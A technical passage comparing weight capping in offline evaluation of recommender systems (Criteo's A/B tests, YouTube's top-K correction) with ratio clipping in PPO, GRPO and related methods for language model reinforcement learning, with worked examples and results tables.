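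Suppose a production system has a click rate of 2%. A new policy chooses familiar items 70% of the time and neglected items 30% of the time. The familiar items have a click rate of 2%, and the neglected items have a click rate of 4% and weights of 1,000. The policy's true click rate is 2.6%. A cap of 100 cuts the neglected items' weights to a tenth, so they contribute only 0.3 × 0.1 × 4% = 0.12%, and the estimate is 1.52%. Because this is below the production system's 2%, the site would reject the new policy, even though it would raise the click rate by 30%.

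When rewards are non-negative, capping makes the estimate too low on average, so a new policy is very likely better than the old one if its capped estimate, minus an allowance for sampling error, is still above the old policy's value. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) uses this property to derive guarantees of improvement. It also shows that subtracting a constant from the rewards makes some of them negative, and the direction of the bias is then unknown. Advantages in language model training have mixed signs for the same reason, so a cap there need not make the estimate too low.

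### Thirty-nine A/B tests at Criteo

Criteo is an advertising company that shows banners with several recommended products. An action in its system is a ranking of products, so the weights can be as extreme as those of the slates discussed earlier. Gilotte and colleagues first looked for a suitable cap using data from one production A/B test, which split users at random between the old system and a new one. They wanted both the variance and the largest possible bias to stay below a 1% improvement, the change they usually hope to detect. The variance was low enough only with a cap below 10², but guaranteeing a low enough bias required a cap above 10²³.

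The second figure overstates the problem because the bound behind it assumes that every capped output earns the maximum reward, while a typical click rate in display advertising is around one in a thousand. To measure the effect of capping in practice, the team used 39 past A/B tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they predicted from the old system's log alone how much the new system would change a click-based metric, then compared the prediction with the online result. They set the cap at 100 and left out uncapped IPS, whose confidence intervals were too wide to favour either system in any test.

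Max capping did poorly. The correlation between its predictions and the online results was −0.15 ± 0.35, so it may well have been zero. The false negative rate was 0.64, so the estimator missed almost two thirds of the real improvements. Gilotte and colleagues attribute both figures to the downward bias, as the set contained more successful changes than harmful ones. They consider false negatives worse than false positives, because a false positive leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while an improvement that fails the offline check never reaches users.

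### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The usual repair is self-normalisation, with w̄ now standing for the weight after either kind of capping:

Σ w̄ · r / Σ w̄

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n matters little in a long log with uncapped weights, because their sum is close to n. Capping lowers the average weight below 1, and dividing by that average scales the estimate back up. This amounts to assuming that the outputs the cap cut off are as good on average as those it kept. In the two-item log with a cap of 5, the average weight is 0.6, and the max-capped estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.53, close to the true 0.56. Zero capping gives 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, the click rate of item A.

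The assumption fails when the cap affects some groups of users more than others. Gilotte and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that has two groups of customers. The new policy shows more bargains to registered customers, who respond well, and changes little for the rest:

| | Registered customers | Unknown customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all customers | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward under the old policy | 10 | 1 |
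| Reward under the new policy | 12 | 1 |
| Share of the weight that survives the cap | 0.7 | 1 |

The old policy is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the new one is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1. The capped numerator is 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 1.74, and the weight left after capping is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97. The self-normalised estimate is 1.74 / 0.97, or about 1.8, which is below 1.9, so the shop would wrongly conclude that the new policy is worse. Dividing by 0.97 scales up every customer's contribution by the same factor, although capping removed weight only from the small group that spends most.

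In general, if s is the share of an output's weight that survives the cap, the self-normalised estimate in a long log differs from the true value by

Cov_π(r, s) / E_π[s]

where Cov_π is the covariance over the target policy's outputs. The error is negative when the cap cuts deepest where rewards are highest. In the shop, it comes to about −0.3.

Normalising within each group fixes the example, because 12 × 0.7 / 0.7 is 12 again. Gilotte and colleagues tried this in two versions. The *piecewise* version trains a model to predict the reward from the context, sorts contexts into groups with similar predictions, and self-normalises within each group. The *pointwise* version treats every context separately. It draws rankings from the new policy, calculates what share of their weight would survive the cap, and divides the capped weight of the logged row by an estimate of that share. The results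 over the 39 tests were:

| Estimator (cap of 100) | Correlation with online results | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max capping | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Self-normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Piecewise | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Pointwise | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of predicted improvements that were real. The differences between neighbouring rows are small compared with the uncertainty, but the difference between the first and last rows is large. Even for the best version, 44% of the predicted improvements were not real.

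The pointwise estimator removes the error that arises because some users click more than others, but it still assumes that the capped recommendations for a given user are no better than the uncapped ones. Gilotte and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that what a shopper already intends to buy affects clicks more than the banner does. That is plausible for advertising, but less so for a service whose users mostly watch or listen to what it suggests. When the two policies have little in common, the share left after capping in a context can also be so small that dividing by it brings back very large weights. Lowering the cap in such contexts fixes this with max capping, but no choice of cap is sure to help with zero capping.

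### Raising the small weights as well

Lichtenberg and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Music, propose a different correction for estimators in which self-normalisation is hard to apply, such as some for rankings. Their *double clipping* also puts a lower bound on the weight:

(1/n) Σ max(min(w, U), 1/L) · r

The constants U and L are both at least 1. Capping large weights at U lowers the estimate, and raising small weights to 1/L increases it, so a suitable choice of L can offset some or all of the downward bias. As U and L approach 1, every weight approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the average reward in the log. Strong double clipping therefore moves the estimate towards the old policy's value, while a strong max cap moves it towards zero.

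The compensation comes from outputs that the new policy avoids, and their rewards need not be related to the rewards that the cap removed. In the two-item log with U = L = 5, the weight of A rises from 1/9 to 1/5, but the estimate rises only from 0.32 to 0.336. Raising A's weight to 1 would give 0.48, still short of 0.56, because users seldom click on A.

In a synthetic test with eight actions and 300 logged rounds, double clipping had a lower mean squared error than max capping. The old and new policies ranked the actions in opposite orders, which produced many large and small weights. Lichtenberg and colleagues set U and L to the same value throughout and say they have no method for choosing the constants.

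### Which item wins when training maximises the estimate

Teams also use these estimators as training objectives, by searching for the policy with the highest estimated value. The bias then affects what the system learns to recommend. Sakhi and colleagues use the propensity floor because the target policy appears only in the numerator, which keeps the estimate linear in π, as their proofs require. That linearity also makes it easy to find the policy that wins. In one context, with an unlimited log, the objective is

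Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / max(μ(y), τ)] · r(y) = Σ π(y) · min(1, μ(y)/τ) · r(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the target policy's choices, in which each item has the score min(1, μ/τ) · r. An average is highest when all the probability goes to the item with the highest score. The winner is therefore the item with the best reward after a discount for having a propensity below τ, as Aouali and Sakhi show. Take a floor of 0.01 and two items:

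| Item | Propensity μ | Click rate | Discount factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.3 | 4% | 1 | 4% |
| Rare | 0.002 | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |

Training selects the familiar item, although users click on the rare one two and a half times as often. More data would not change this, since the calculation already assumes an infinite log. Training would select the rare item only if its propensity were above 0.004 or the floor were below 0.005. In a large catalogue, the floor may exceed the propensity of every item. The score is then proportional to μ · r, so training selects the item with the most clicks in the log, without correcting for how often the system showed it.

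Max capping leads to a different policy. Since μ · min(π/μ, c) is the smaller of π and c · μ, showing an item with probability up to c · μ adds its full reward to the objective, and any probability beyond that adds nothing. The best policy therefore starts with the highest-reward item and gives each item a probability of up to c · μ until the total reaches 1. With a cap of 100, which corresponds to the floor of 0.01, the rare item gets 100 × 0.002 = 20% of the showings and the familiar one gets 80%. The difference would grow if the site retrained on the new policy's data. After max capping, the next log would contain the rare item often enough that the cap would no longer matter, but after the floor it would not contain the item at all unless the site kept some exploration.

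Aouali and Sakhi also analyse a smoother alternative, which divides by μ^α, with α between 0 and 1. The item with the largest r · μ^(1−α) wins, so every item is penalised to some degree for being rare. The rare item wins by 5.4% to 3.5% when α = 0.9, but loses by 1.6% to 2.8% when α = 0.7.

### YouTube's capped weight

The best-known deployment of a capped weight in training is the YouTube recommender of Chen and colleagues. Their model proposes candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, and a separate system ranks them before users see them. Its update averages the following over logged recommendations:

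min(π(y|x) / μ(y|x), c) · R · ∇ log π(y|x)

R is the reward that the user generates over the next four to ten hours, and μ is the estimated behaviour policy. The capped weight is a factor outside the gradient, so the update has the same form as truncated importance sampling in language model training. The weight omits the ratios for later recommendations and the ratio of how often each policy brings users into state x.

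A second change accounts for the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos at once. Weighting whole pages would bring back the enormous weights of slates, so Chen and colleagues assume that a user engages with at most one video per page, and that its reward doesn't depend on the others. If the system draws K videos independently from π and removes duplicates, a given video appears on the page with probability

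α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Putting α in place of π in the weighted gradient gives

(α/μ) · ∇ log α = ∇α / μ = K(1 − π)^(K−1) · (π/μ) · ∇ log π

The update therefore equals the update for a single recommendation multiplied by the *top-K factor*, K(1 − π)^(K−1). For K = 16, this factor is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.001, 3.3 at 0.1, and about 0.0005 at 0.5. Training raises the probability of a promising video quickly, then nearly stops once the video is almost certain to be on the page, which leaves probability for other videos. Ratio clipping in PPO can also stop an update, but this depends on how far the probability has moved from its old value, whereas the top-K factor depends only on the current probability.

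In a simulation with ten items, one was worth 10, another 9, and the other eight 1 each. The behaviour policy was uniform, and each page showed two recommendations. Training with the ordinary weight put almost all the probability on the best item. With the top-K factor, the second-best item also received a substantial share.

Chen and colleagues then ran a series of live experiments. Each one started from the system that the previous one had produced, so the gains do not add up to a total:

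| Change | Effect on viewing time | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the importance weight | No significant change | 0.53% more videos viewed |
| Adding the top-K factor with K = 16, with a cap of e³ (about 20) | +0.85% | 0.16% fewer videos viewed |
| Raising the cap from e³ to e⁵ (about 148) | −0.52% | |

The importance weight nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old system's most frequent choices, without reducing viewing time. Correcting for how often older systems had shown each video would be expected to increase that share. In later tests of the top-K factor, viewing time fell by 0.66% with K = 1, which switches the factor off, and by 0.35% with K = 2.

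Chen and colleagues attribute the worse performance with the higher cap to overfitting, because larger weights can make the policy rely too heavily on a few logged recommendations that happened to earn a high reward. Errors in the estimated propensities could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. It compares only two caps, so although 20 works better than 148, another value might be better still. Self-normalisation and a penalty on moving away from the behaviour policy brought no further improvement.

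A recent successor uses a much lower cap. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* trains a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions, with weights that combine up to ten steps of a listening session. Of the caps tested (0.5, 1, 5 and 10), 0.5 gave the highest capped IPS estimate of reward per session, 1.47 compared with 1.16 for a cap of 10. A second estimate, which combines the weights with a model of user feedback, was 0.63 for both of these caps.

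The second estimate is more believable. Sessions in the test data earned 0.59 on average, and the feedback model alone predicted about 0.54 for the new policy, so 1.47 is implausibly high. With non-negative rewards and correct propensities, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the excess probably comes from errors in the learned behaviour policy, which the paper names as one of the causes. None of these policies has been tested on real users.

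A cap of 0.5 gives the same weight to every recommendation whose uncapped weight is 0.5 or more. The training procedure divides each update by the sum of the weights, so only their relative size matters. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated behaviour policy, so every weight starts at 1 and the cap lowers it to 0.5. After that, the correction can only reduce the influence of recommendations that the new policy is less than half as likely to make as the estimated behaviour policy. It never gives extra influence to recommendations that the old system neglected.

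## Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves while it trains on one batch of rollouts, whereas a recommender's cap limits the weight of any one logged row.

### One training iteration

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems with a typical loop:

1. The current model writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts, 1,024 in total.
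2. The software stores the log-probability of every token and keeps it fixed. These stored values supply the denominator μ.
3. A program checks each response and assigns a reward of 1 or 0, from which the software computes advantages. These stay fixed too.
4. The trainer splits the batch into eight minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. At every step, it computes the tokens' log-probabilities under the current weights and obtains each ratio as w = exp(log π − log μ).
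5. The trainer discards the batch, and the updated model writes the next one.

At the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 if the sampler and trainer assign the same token probabilities, so clipping leaves the gradient unchanged. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, a run can therefore have clipping enabled without it ever taking effect. From the second step on, the network has changed, so ratios can differ from 1 even for tokens in minibatches the trainer has not yet used.

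If the stored probabilities come from the sampler, the first ratios differ slightly from 1 because the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Many implementations avoid this by recomputing the stored values with the trainer, but clipping then no longer accounts for the mismatch. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,460 mathematics problems that their small model could already solve. Training stayed stable when they limited how far the policy could move from the sampler's probabilities, but when they measured the change from recomputed probabilities instead, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

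### The PPO objective

For a token with ratio w and advantage A, PPO maximises the average of

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearer end of the range, and ε is usually 0.2. The product w · A on its own is the *unclipped surrogate*, and its gradient is the weighted policy gradient from before, w · A · ∇ log π. Inside the range, the two terms are equal and clipping does nothing. Outside it, there are four cases, shown here for advantages of +1 and −1:

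| Advantage | Ratio | w · A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient: its probability has risen enough |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Full gradient, pushing its probability back up |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Full gradient, pushing its probability back down |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient: its probability has fallen enough |

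The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. All tokens share one network, so updates for other tokens can halve the probability of a token with a positive advantage. If the objective contained only the clipped term, it would be flat at a ratio of 0.5, and the token would contribute no gradient to raise its probability again.

The smaller of two numbers is never larger than either, so the PPO objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate for either sign of the advantage. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, makes this plainer by rewriting the objective as

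min( w · A, A + ε|A| )

Clipping w and then multiplying by A gives the same result as clipping w · A to the range from A − ε|A| to A + ε|A|. Taking the minimum of this result and w · A removes the lower limit but keeps the upper one, so a token can contribute at most A + ε|A| to the objective. With ε = 0.2, this maximum is 1.2 for an advantage of +1 and −0.8 for an advantage of −1.

A flat objective removes the incentive to move the ratio further, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside the range. Because probabilities must sum to one, a change that keeps one token's ratio within the range can push another's outside it. Suppose a policy has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the more common one has a negative advantage. Lowering that token's probability to 0.72 brings its ratio to 0.8, the lower edge of the range. The other token then has a probability of 0.28 and a ratio of 2.8.

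Liu also shows that ratios stay moderate in practice because the same token can have a positive advantage in some samples and a negative one in others. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the positive samples no longer affect it, but the negative ones still push it down. If each ratio can vary independently, its best value is the upper edge of the clipping range when the average advantage is positive and the lower edge when it is negative, however small that average is. Adding the same constant to every advantage can therefore change which policy maximizes PPO's objective, although it doesn't change the expected gradient when the data come from the current policy.

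### The GRPO objective

PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards and so estimate an advantage for each token. GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between G responses to the same prompt. If R_i is the reward of response i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. If all eight responses are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy.

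The objective for one prompt, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write it in *BandPO*, is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min( w_{i,t} · A_i, clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL

Here T_i is the number of tokens in response i, w_{i,t} is the ratio of its t-th token, and the last term penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model. Cai and colleagues omit this penalty, as is common for reasoning tasks.

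All tokens in a response share one advantage, but each has its own ratio. In a correct response, a token whose ratio has reached 1.3 stops receiving a gradient, while the next token, with a ratio of 1.1, continues to gain probability. Other methods clip a single ratio for the whole response.

### Why the upper limit is often higher

The training recipe DAPO keeps the lower limit on the ratio at 0.8 but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise only from 0.08 to 0.096 before its gradient stops, even if the token always leads to correct answers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the higher limit as a way to give unlikely but useful tokens more room to grow, which keeps the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early.

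Researchers track this risk through *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. When the clipping range is symmetric, the upper limit has the stronger effect, so entropy falls even when rewards are random.

In their own tests on four models, raising the upper limit to 1.28 improved average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points for three models and reduced it by 0.7 points for the fourth. The change is small for any single token. For example, a token with probability 0.08 can now reach 0.102. Letting it reach 0.48 would require an upper limit of 6, which would not constrain a token with probability 0.8 because that token's ratio cannot exceed 1.25.

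### The trust region that clipping approximates

PPO's surrogate is accurate only while the new policy stays close to the old one, because token-level ratios don't correct for the change in how often each prefix occurs. An exact correction would multiply each token's term by the ratios of all the tokens before it. PPO leaves these products out because they become extreme in long responses.

The resulting error can be large even when every ratio is inside the clipping range. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 only if all ten of its tokens are right. The old policy gets each token right with probability 0.90 and the new one with probability 0.99, so the ratio for each correct token is 1.1. The success rate rises from 0.35 to 0.90, a gain of about 0.56. The surrogate adds up the ratio changes separately and predicts a gain of 0.35 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.35.

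A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), measures closeness by a divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions. One such measure is *total variation*, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Qi and colleagues adapt TRPO's guarantee to responses of up to T tokens:

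V(π) − V(μ) ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T − 1) · D²

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute reward and D is the largest total variation after any prefix. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the old one. TRPO maximises the surrogate under a limit on the divergence, but this requires information about the curvature of the divergence, which is too costly to compute for large models. PPO's clipping is a cheap substitute. For one prefix,

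total variation = ½ · E_μ[|w − 1|]

so the distance of a sampled token's ratio from 1 is a rough estimate of the divergence, based on a single token.

The trust-region guarantee is far too weak to justify the settings used in practice. With 1,000 tokens, rewards of at most 1 and D = 0.001, the penalty is about 2, which is more than any policy could gain. With D = 0.15, the penalty is about 45,000. Trust-region theory explains why limiting policy changes helps, but researchers choose the size of the limit by experiment.

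The same analysis suggests that a token's position should matter, because changing a token alters the context of every token after it. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the bound on the error gives a change at the first token about ten times the weight of the same change at token 900. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets stricter limits for early tokens and also limits the average change accumulated over each prefix. Its method had the best average scores on the AIME mathematics competitions at every model size tested.

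### Rare tokens and common tokens

Several papers from 2026 argue that a fixed ratio range is poorly suited to large vocabularies because it doesn't account for how much probability moves. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 moves only 0.001 of the probability but gives a ratio of 2. With a 0.2 range and a positive advantage, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability exceeds 0.0012. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 190 times as much, but the ratio is about 0.81, so the change isn't clipped. Qi and colleagues conclude that PPO slows learning by restricting rare tokens and risks instability by letting common ones move too far.

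Low-probability tokens are common enough for this to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 1% or less. Qi and colleagues found that most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. The most frequently clipped tokens include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and they take this as a sign that clipping blocks tokens important for reasoning. But their lists also contain "the" and the comma, and it is hard to tell whether clipping disproportionately affects important tokens without knowing how often each token occurs.

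An experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with clipping limits removed only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing both limits worked best and made learning substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning only a little, which fits poorly with the usual explanation of DAPO's asymmetric range. Removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, but entropy later collapsed and the reward dropped.

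There is weaker evidence that ratio clipping lets the probabilities of common tokens change too much. Qi and colleagues started from unstable training without clipping and blocked only updates to tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. A fall that large always brings the ratio to 0.5 or below, so an ordinary clipping range of 0.2 would block these updates too. The experiment supports having some limit, but it doesn't show that limiting the change in probability is better than limiting the ratio.

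### Limits that depend on probability

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's four cases but changes the test for having moved too far. One version stops the gradient when the token's probability has changed by more than a threshold δ in the direction the advantage favours. This is equivalent to a ratio range of 1 ± δ/μ, which is wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. Another version groups all the other tokens together and limits the KL divergence between the two resulting two-way distributions. The limits compare as follows:

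| Rule | A token at 0.001 can rise to | A token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio range of 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.79 |
| Probability change of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

In five large experiments on mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with an asymmetric range. It also did better in training on human preferences. After adjustment for response length, the DPPO model won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the GRPO model won 77.1%.

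Four of the five large experiments used a threshold of 0.2 for the change in probability. Any fall of more than 0.2 takes the ratio below 0.8, so this version never blocks a fall that a 0.2 ratio range would allow, and it permits the move from 0.99 to 0.80. Its gains in those runs must come almost entirely from allowing larger changes in the probabilities of less common tokens. The KL version restricts common tokens more tightly, and it also beat the baselines.

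Li and colleagues reached the same KL limit independently, by calculating the highest and lowest ratio that a token can have while the whole distribution stays within a given divergence. The table shows their results as average accuracy, in percent, on the three competitions:

| Model | Symmetric range | Asymmetric range | KL limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
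| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

For the 3B model, increases in the probability of tokens that started below 0.2 made up about a fifth of all clipping under either ratio range, and as much as 60% early in training under the symmetric range. The KL limit reduced this share to nearly zero. With the KL limit, entropy settled at about 0.2, ten times its level under the symmetric range, even though the two rules clipped a similar share of tokens overall.

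Cai and colleagues compared a wider set of rules on one model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Each score is an average over four benchmarks:

| Limited quantity | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, from 0.8 to 1.2 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| Ratio, from 0.8 to about 1.25 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| Change in probability (DPPO) | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| μ · (w − 1)² | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| μ times the absolute value of log w | 41.5 | 59.7 |

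The rule in the last row did best on both kinds of task. By itself, its upper limit has no effect on tokens with probabilities below about 0.09, because their ratios cannot grow enough to reach it. But all the runs also had an outer bound of 10 on the ratio, so the ratios of rare tokens were still limited.

### Pulling the policy back

PPO and DPPO both give a token no gradient once it has moved too far, so nothing in its own term brings it back. Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's sudden stop with a multiplier on the gradient. For a token moving away from its old probability, the multiplier is

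1 − |π − μ| / δ

With δ = 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.03 keeps 80% of its gradient, one that has moved by 0.15 keeps none, and one that has moved by 0.18 gets 20% of its gradient in the opposite direction. Across six training settings, this method matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the alternatives, while ratio-based methods were often unstable, especially at low numerical precision. A variant that kept DPPO's rule inside the limit and applied the multiplier only outside it did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from reversing the gradient outside the limit.

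The same experiments also tested the surrogate without a limit. It did well in some settings, sometimes better than the clipped versions, but its performance fell in three of the six. On a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. A badly chosen limit can therefore be worse than none, but training without a limit is unreliable.

These replacements still use the ratio to decide whether a token is moving towards or away from the old policy. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) criticises this because the ratio of one sampled token may not show whether the whole distribution is moving away. It proposes using the divergence to determine the direction as well.

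### Results in favour of the plain ratio

In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, the asymmetric ratio range scored half a point higher than DPPO on code. The difference is too small to show that the ratio is better, but the result suggests that most of DPPO's advantage on code can be obtained by just raising the upper limit of the ratio. Their full set of rules adds a second limit, on the change in probability, that differs from DPPO's only by a factor of two in the threshold. It scored 1.1 points higher on code and 2.7 points lower on mathematics.

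Li and colleagues' results also depend on tuning. When they used a KL limit of 0.03 instead of 0.05, the 3B model scored 20.4, and with 0.10 it scored 20.3. Neither was better than the 20.5 it scored with the asymmetric ratio range. On the 7B model, all three KL limits scored higher than both ratio ranges.

Much of the case against ratio clipping comes from one group of researchers. The papers on DPPO, its smooth version and stricter limits for early tokens all share an author with a follow-up by Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026). The follow-up, *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model with a critic. The reward collapsed under PPO's clipping and stayed stable under DPPO's, but a slight change in how the critic's predictions were used to compute the advantages made DPPO unstable too.

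## What one sample contributes under clipping and under capping

A limit on the ratio affects training only through the gradient. Under each of the rules described so far, one sample contributes ∇ log π times a factor. Without a limit, the factor is w · A, the ratio times the advantage. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor to compare training objectives for recommenders. The factor also shows where clipping and capping agree.

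### The factor under four rules

The table compares PPO with three ways of applying a bound of 2. With a *differentiated cap*, the objective is min(w, 2) · A and the optimiser differentiates through the minimum. With a *constant capped weight*, the optimiser treats min(w, 2) as a fixed number, as in YouTube's update and in truncated importance sampling.

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO, range 0.2 | Differentiated cap of 2 | Constant weight capped at 2 | Zero capping at 2 |
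|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | +1 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The rules differ most at a ratio of 5. PPO gives the sample a factor of 0 if the advantage is positive and the full −5 if it is negative. Differentiating through the cap gives 0 in both cases, because min(w, 2) is flat above 2. Treating the capped weight as a constant gives +2 for a positive advantage and −2 for a negative one.

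Zero capping gives the same gradient as the differentiated cap in every row, although the two rules can give very different estimates of a policy's value. With a bound of 5, the estimate from the two-item log was 0.02 under zero capping and 0.32 under max capping. When a sample's weight is above the bound, zero capping adds nothing to the estimate and max capping adds a constant, so the sample's gradient is zero under both rules. The choice between them therefore matters for gradient training only if the software treats the weight as a constant.

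PPO is closer to capped IPS than it appears in the table. For a positive advantage, its objective simplifies to min(w, 1.2) · A, which is max capping with c = 1.2. For a negative advantage, it simplifies to max(w, 0.8) · A, which keeps the weight from falling below 0.8 but sets no upper limit. So with non-negative rewards, PPO's objective is the max-capped IPS estimate with an unusually low cap, provided that both use the same ratio. The two methods differ when rewards can be negative or when the capped weight is a constant.

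### Stopping the gradient or bounding it

A policy trained with a differentiated cap learns something different from one trained with a constant weight. The table uses the earlier log of 100 showings, with μ = (0.9, 0.1), 18 clicks on A and 6 on B, and treats the clicks as advantages. The middle column gives the average gradient when the policy already shows B 90% of the time. A positive number moves the policy further towards B, the better item. The last column shows where training on this fixed log ends up.

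| Rule | Average gradient at π = (0.1, 0.9) | Final share of showings for B |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | +0.036 | 100% |
| Constant weight capped at 5 | +0.012 | 100% |
| Differentiated cap of 5 | −0.018 | 50% |
| PPO, range 0.2 | −0.018 | 12% |
| No weight | −0.156 | 25% |

Under the differentiated cap, clicks on B stop affecting the policy once B's ratio reaches 5, at a probability of 0.5. Beyond that point, only clicks on A have an effect, and they lower B's probability. PPO works the same way, but its limit is at a probability of 0.12. On this log, PPO does worse than training without weights.

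That results from using PPO on a fixed log, which is not how developers use it. If the site deployed the 12% policy, collected a new log and trained again, the limit would rise to 14.4%, and B would pass 90% after 13 rounds. A narrow range around 1 makes sense when the next batch is easy to collect. In the standard PPO loop, a ratio of 1.5 means training has already raised the token's probability by half, but in a recommender's log, a ratio of 50 may only mean that the old system rarely showed a good item. Discarding that row would remove the evidence the new policy needs. Recommender caps are therefore much higher, about 20 at YouTube and 100 at Criteo.

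The constant capped weight doesn't follow the gradient of the capped estimate. Above the cap, it follows the gradient of

c · (1 + log(w/c)) · A

which keeps growing with w, only more slowly. For w = 5 and c = 2, this multiplies the advantage by 3.8, compared with 2 for the capped estimate and 5 for the uncapped one. The cap can still bias the result. With a cap of 2 instead of 5, training on the two-item log settles at 60% for B, because B's clicks lose weight as its probability grows. The differentiated cap of 2 would settle at 20%.

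### Pessimism and the sign of the reward

Capping can only lower the average estimate when rewards are non-negative, which makes it *pessimistic*, but raises it when rewards are negative. For example, under a cap of 5, a sample with a weight of 9 and a reward of −1 contributes −5 instead of −9, which overstates the policy's value.

Suppose item A earns 0 on average and item B earns −0.5, because many people press "dislike" when they see it. The policy that shows B 90% of the time is worth −0.45. With a cap of 5, its estimated value from a long log is 0.1 × 5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, which is too high.

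Shifting the rewards until none is negative restores the guarantee. If b is large enough that r + b is never below zero, then

E_μ[min(w, c) · (r + b)] − b ≤ V(π)

With rewards between −1 and 1, b is 1. The shifted rewards average 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the capped estimate is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. Subtracting 1 gives −0.65, which is below −0.45. Capping removed 0.4 of the total weight, and the shift in effect assigns the worst possible reward, −1, to that missing part, giving −0.25 − 0.4 = −0.65. The lower end of Bottou and colleagues' inner interval works the same way, with a worst reward of 0. When the shifted estimate is used as a training objective, it penalises policies for choosing outputs whose weights exceed the cap.

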